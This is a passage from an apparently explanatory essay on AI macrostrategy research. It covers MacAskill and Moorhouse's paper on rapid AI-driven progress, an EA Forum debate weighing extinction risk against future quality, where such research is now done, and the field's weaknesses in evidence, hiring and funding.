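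*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the term slightly differently, for developments that force people to make important decisions that are hard to reverse. It argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, so that many such decisions arrive in quick succession. Its list includes AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. It also includes opportunities, such as better ways for groups to make decisions.

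A parliament that takes five years to pass a law may cope with one new technology a decade, but not with ten in five years. This reason for concern about speed depends little on astronomical numbers of future people, so someone who cares only about people now alive could accept this part of the argument if she expects AI to advance that quickly.

### The Existential Choices debate

In March 2025, members of the EA Forum spent a week debating whether people should, "on the margin", put "reducing the chance of our extinction" ahead of making the future better if we survive (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*). "On the margin" referred to where the next talented person or funder would do the most good. Tremlett (2025) announced that users would place their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could add their reasons. MacAskill, Mogensen and three other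 guests also took part in a written symposium.

In the forum's *Discussion Thread*, several people favoured preventing extinction because they saw no other reliable way to improve the future. One accepted that raising the future from 0% to 1% of its possible value is worth as much as raising it from 98% to 99%, but thought extinction might be the only event with predictable, lasting effects. Another said that preventing extinction is supported by people with a wider range of moral views than any particular vision of a good society is. On the other side, some doubted that the future would contain more happiness than suffering, and one thought that far fewer people were working on how to make the future good than on preventing extinction.

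The wording made the votes hard to interpret. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so if AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that would not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most work on AI safety therefore belonged on the "better futures" side. One participant deliberately ignored the footnote. Two people who thought AI takeover was the most important problem could have voted at opposite ends of the scale, so the votes are a poor guide to what the community wants to fund.

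They are an even poorer guide to wider opinion, since the voters chose to take part and mostly shared an interest in effective altruism. A user called jackva objected to holding the debate at all, because he thought that few projects clearly serve one aim and not the other, and that talk of trading off extinction against other losses would alienate possible allies. He is probably right about much current work. A treaty that prevents war between great powers, for example, reduces both the risk of extinction and the risk that a victor imposes its values on everyone. But the aims do conflict in some cases, as with a permanent world government, and funders will then have to choose between them even if they have never discussed the conflict.

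### Where the work is done now

80,000 Hours considers Forethought, which publishes MacAskill and Moorhouse's work, the clearest current example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. When Moorhouse and MacAskill announced their 2025 paper, they said it set the high-level agenda for Forethought's likely work. Bostrom continues his research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. The Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre that published many of the papers on longtermism, released a research agenda in 2024 and has since shut down, leaving the subject with a smaller place in universities than it had five years ago.

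Much of the remaining work takes place in small nonprofits and within larger organisations. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, and ACS Research studies gradual disempowerment. The Center on Long-Term Risk and the funder Macroscopic Ventures work on avoiding the worst futures. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. It warns applicants that jobs are scarce and people who work alone or in universities may get less useful feedback.

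### What the approach costs

Macrostrategy researchers rarely find out whether they were right. They can't compare this century with a version of it in which hardware improved more slowly, as a doctor can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that these researchers often study systems and political situations that don't exist yet, which makes their conclusions hard to check.

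Macrostrategy research has some claim to influence. Researchers looking for neglected problems were among the first to take the welfare of AI systems seriously, and the AI company Anthropic now works on it. Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General after writing *The Precipice*. These examples show that the ideas spread, not that they are correct or made anyone safer.

FHI's early interest in AI is better evidence. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers expected slow progress when FHI began to study radical possibilities, and he considers the later advances a partial vindication. They suggest that FHI chose its topics well, but they don't show that its advice on those topics was sound. The growth of effective altruism was one of the few trends that Bostrom called "robustly good" in 2014. That judgement looked less secure after Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in 2022, even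 if the movement has done more good than harm.

Without tests, macrostrategy research depends heavily on the researchers' own judgement, and a small group can easily come to share mistakes. FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered to extend only about 30% of them. Sandberg says this let the institute take chances on unusual people and keep those who loved the work. It also gave FHI's leaders considerable power over which ways of thinking survived. FHI cared little about mainstream acceptance, which freed it to study unfashionable questions but weakened one of the usual checks on bad ideas. Funding is also concentrated. Open Philanthropy, FHI's most important funder in its later years, is now called Coefficient Giving and appears on 80,000 Hours' list of places to do macrostrategy research. Even someone who shares the field's values therefore has good reason to take seriously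 Cremer and Kemp's call for more varied researchers and methods.

The common measure also leaves out everything about a disaster except its effect on humanity's long-term prospects, so it gives no clear answer about disasters from which humanity would recover. Bostrom put "prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes" in the last column of his table because a smaller disaster might lead people to build better defences against a larger one, and he could not tell whether preventing it would help or harm in the long run. But the people it would kill, and almost any government responsible for protecting them, would clearly want it prevented.
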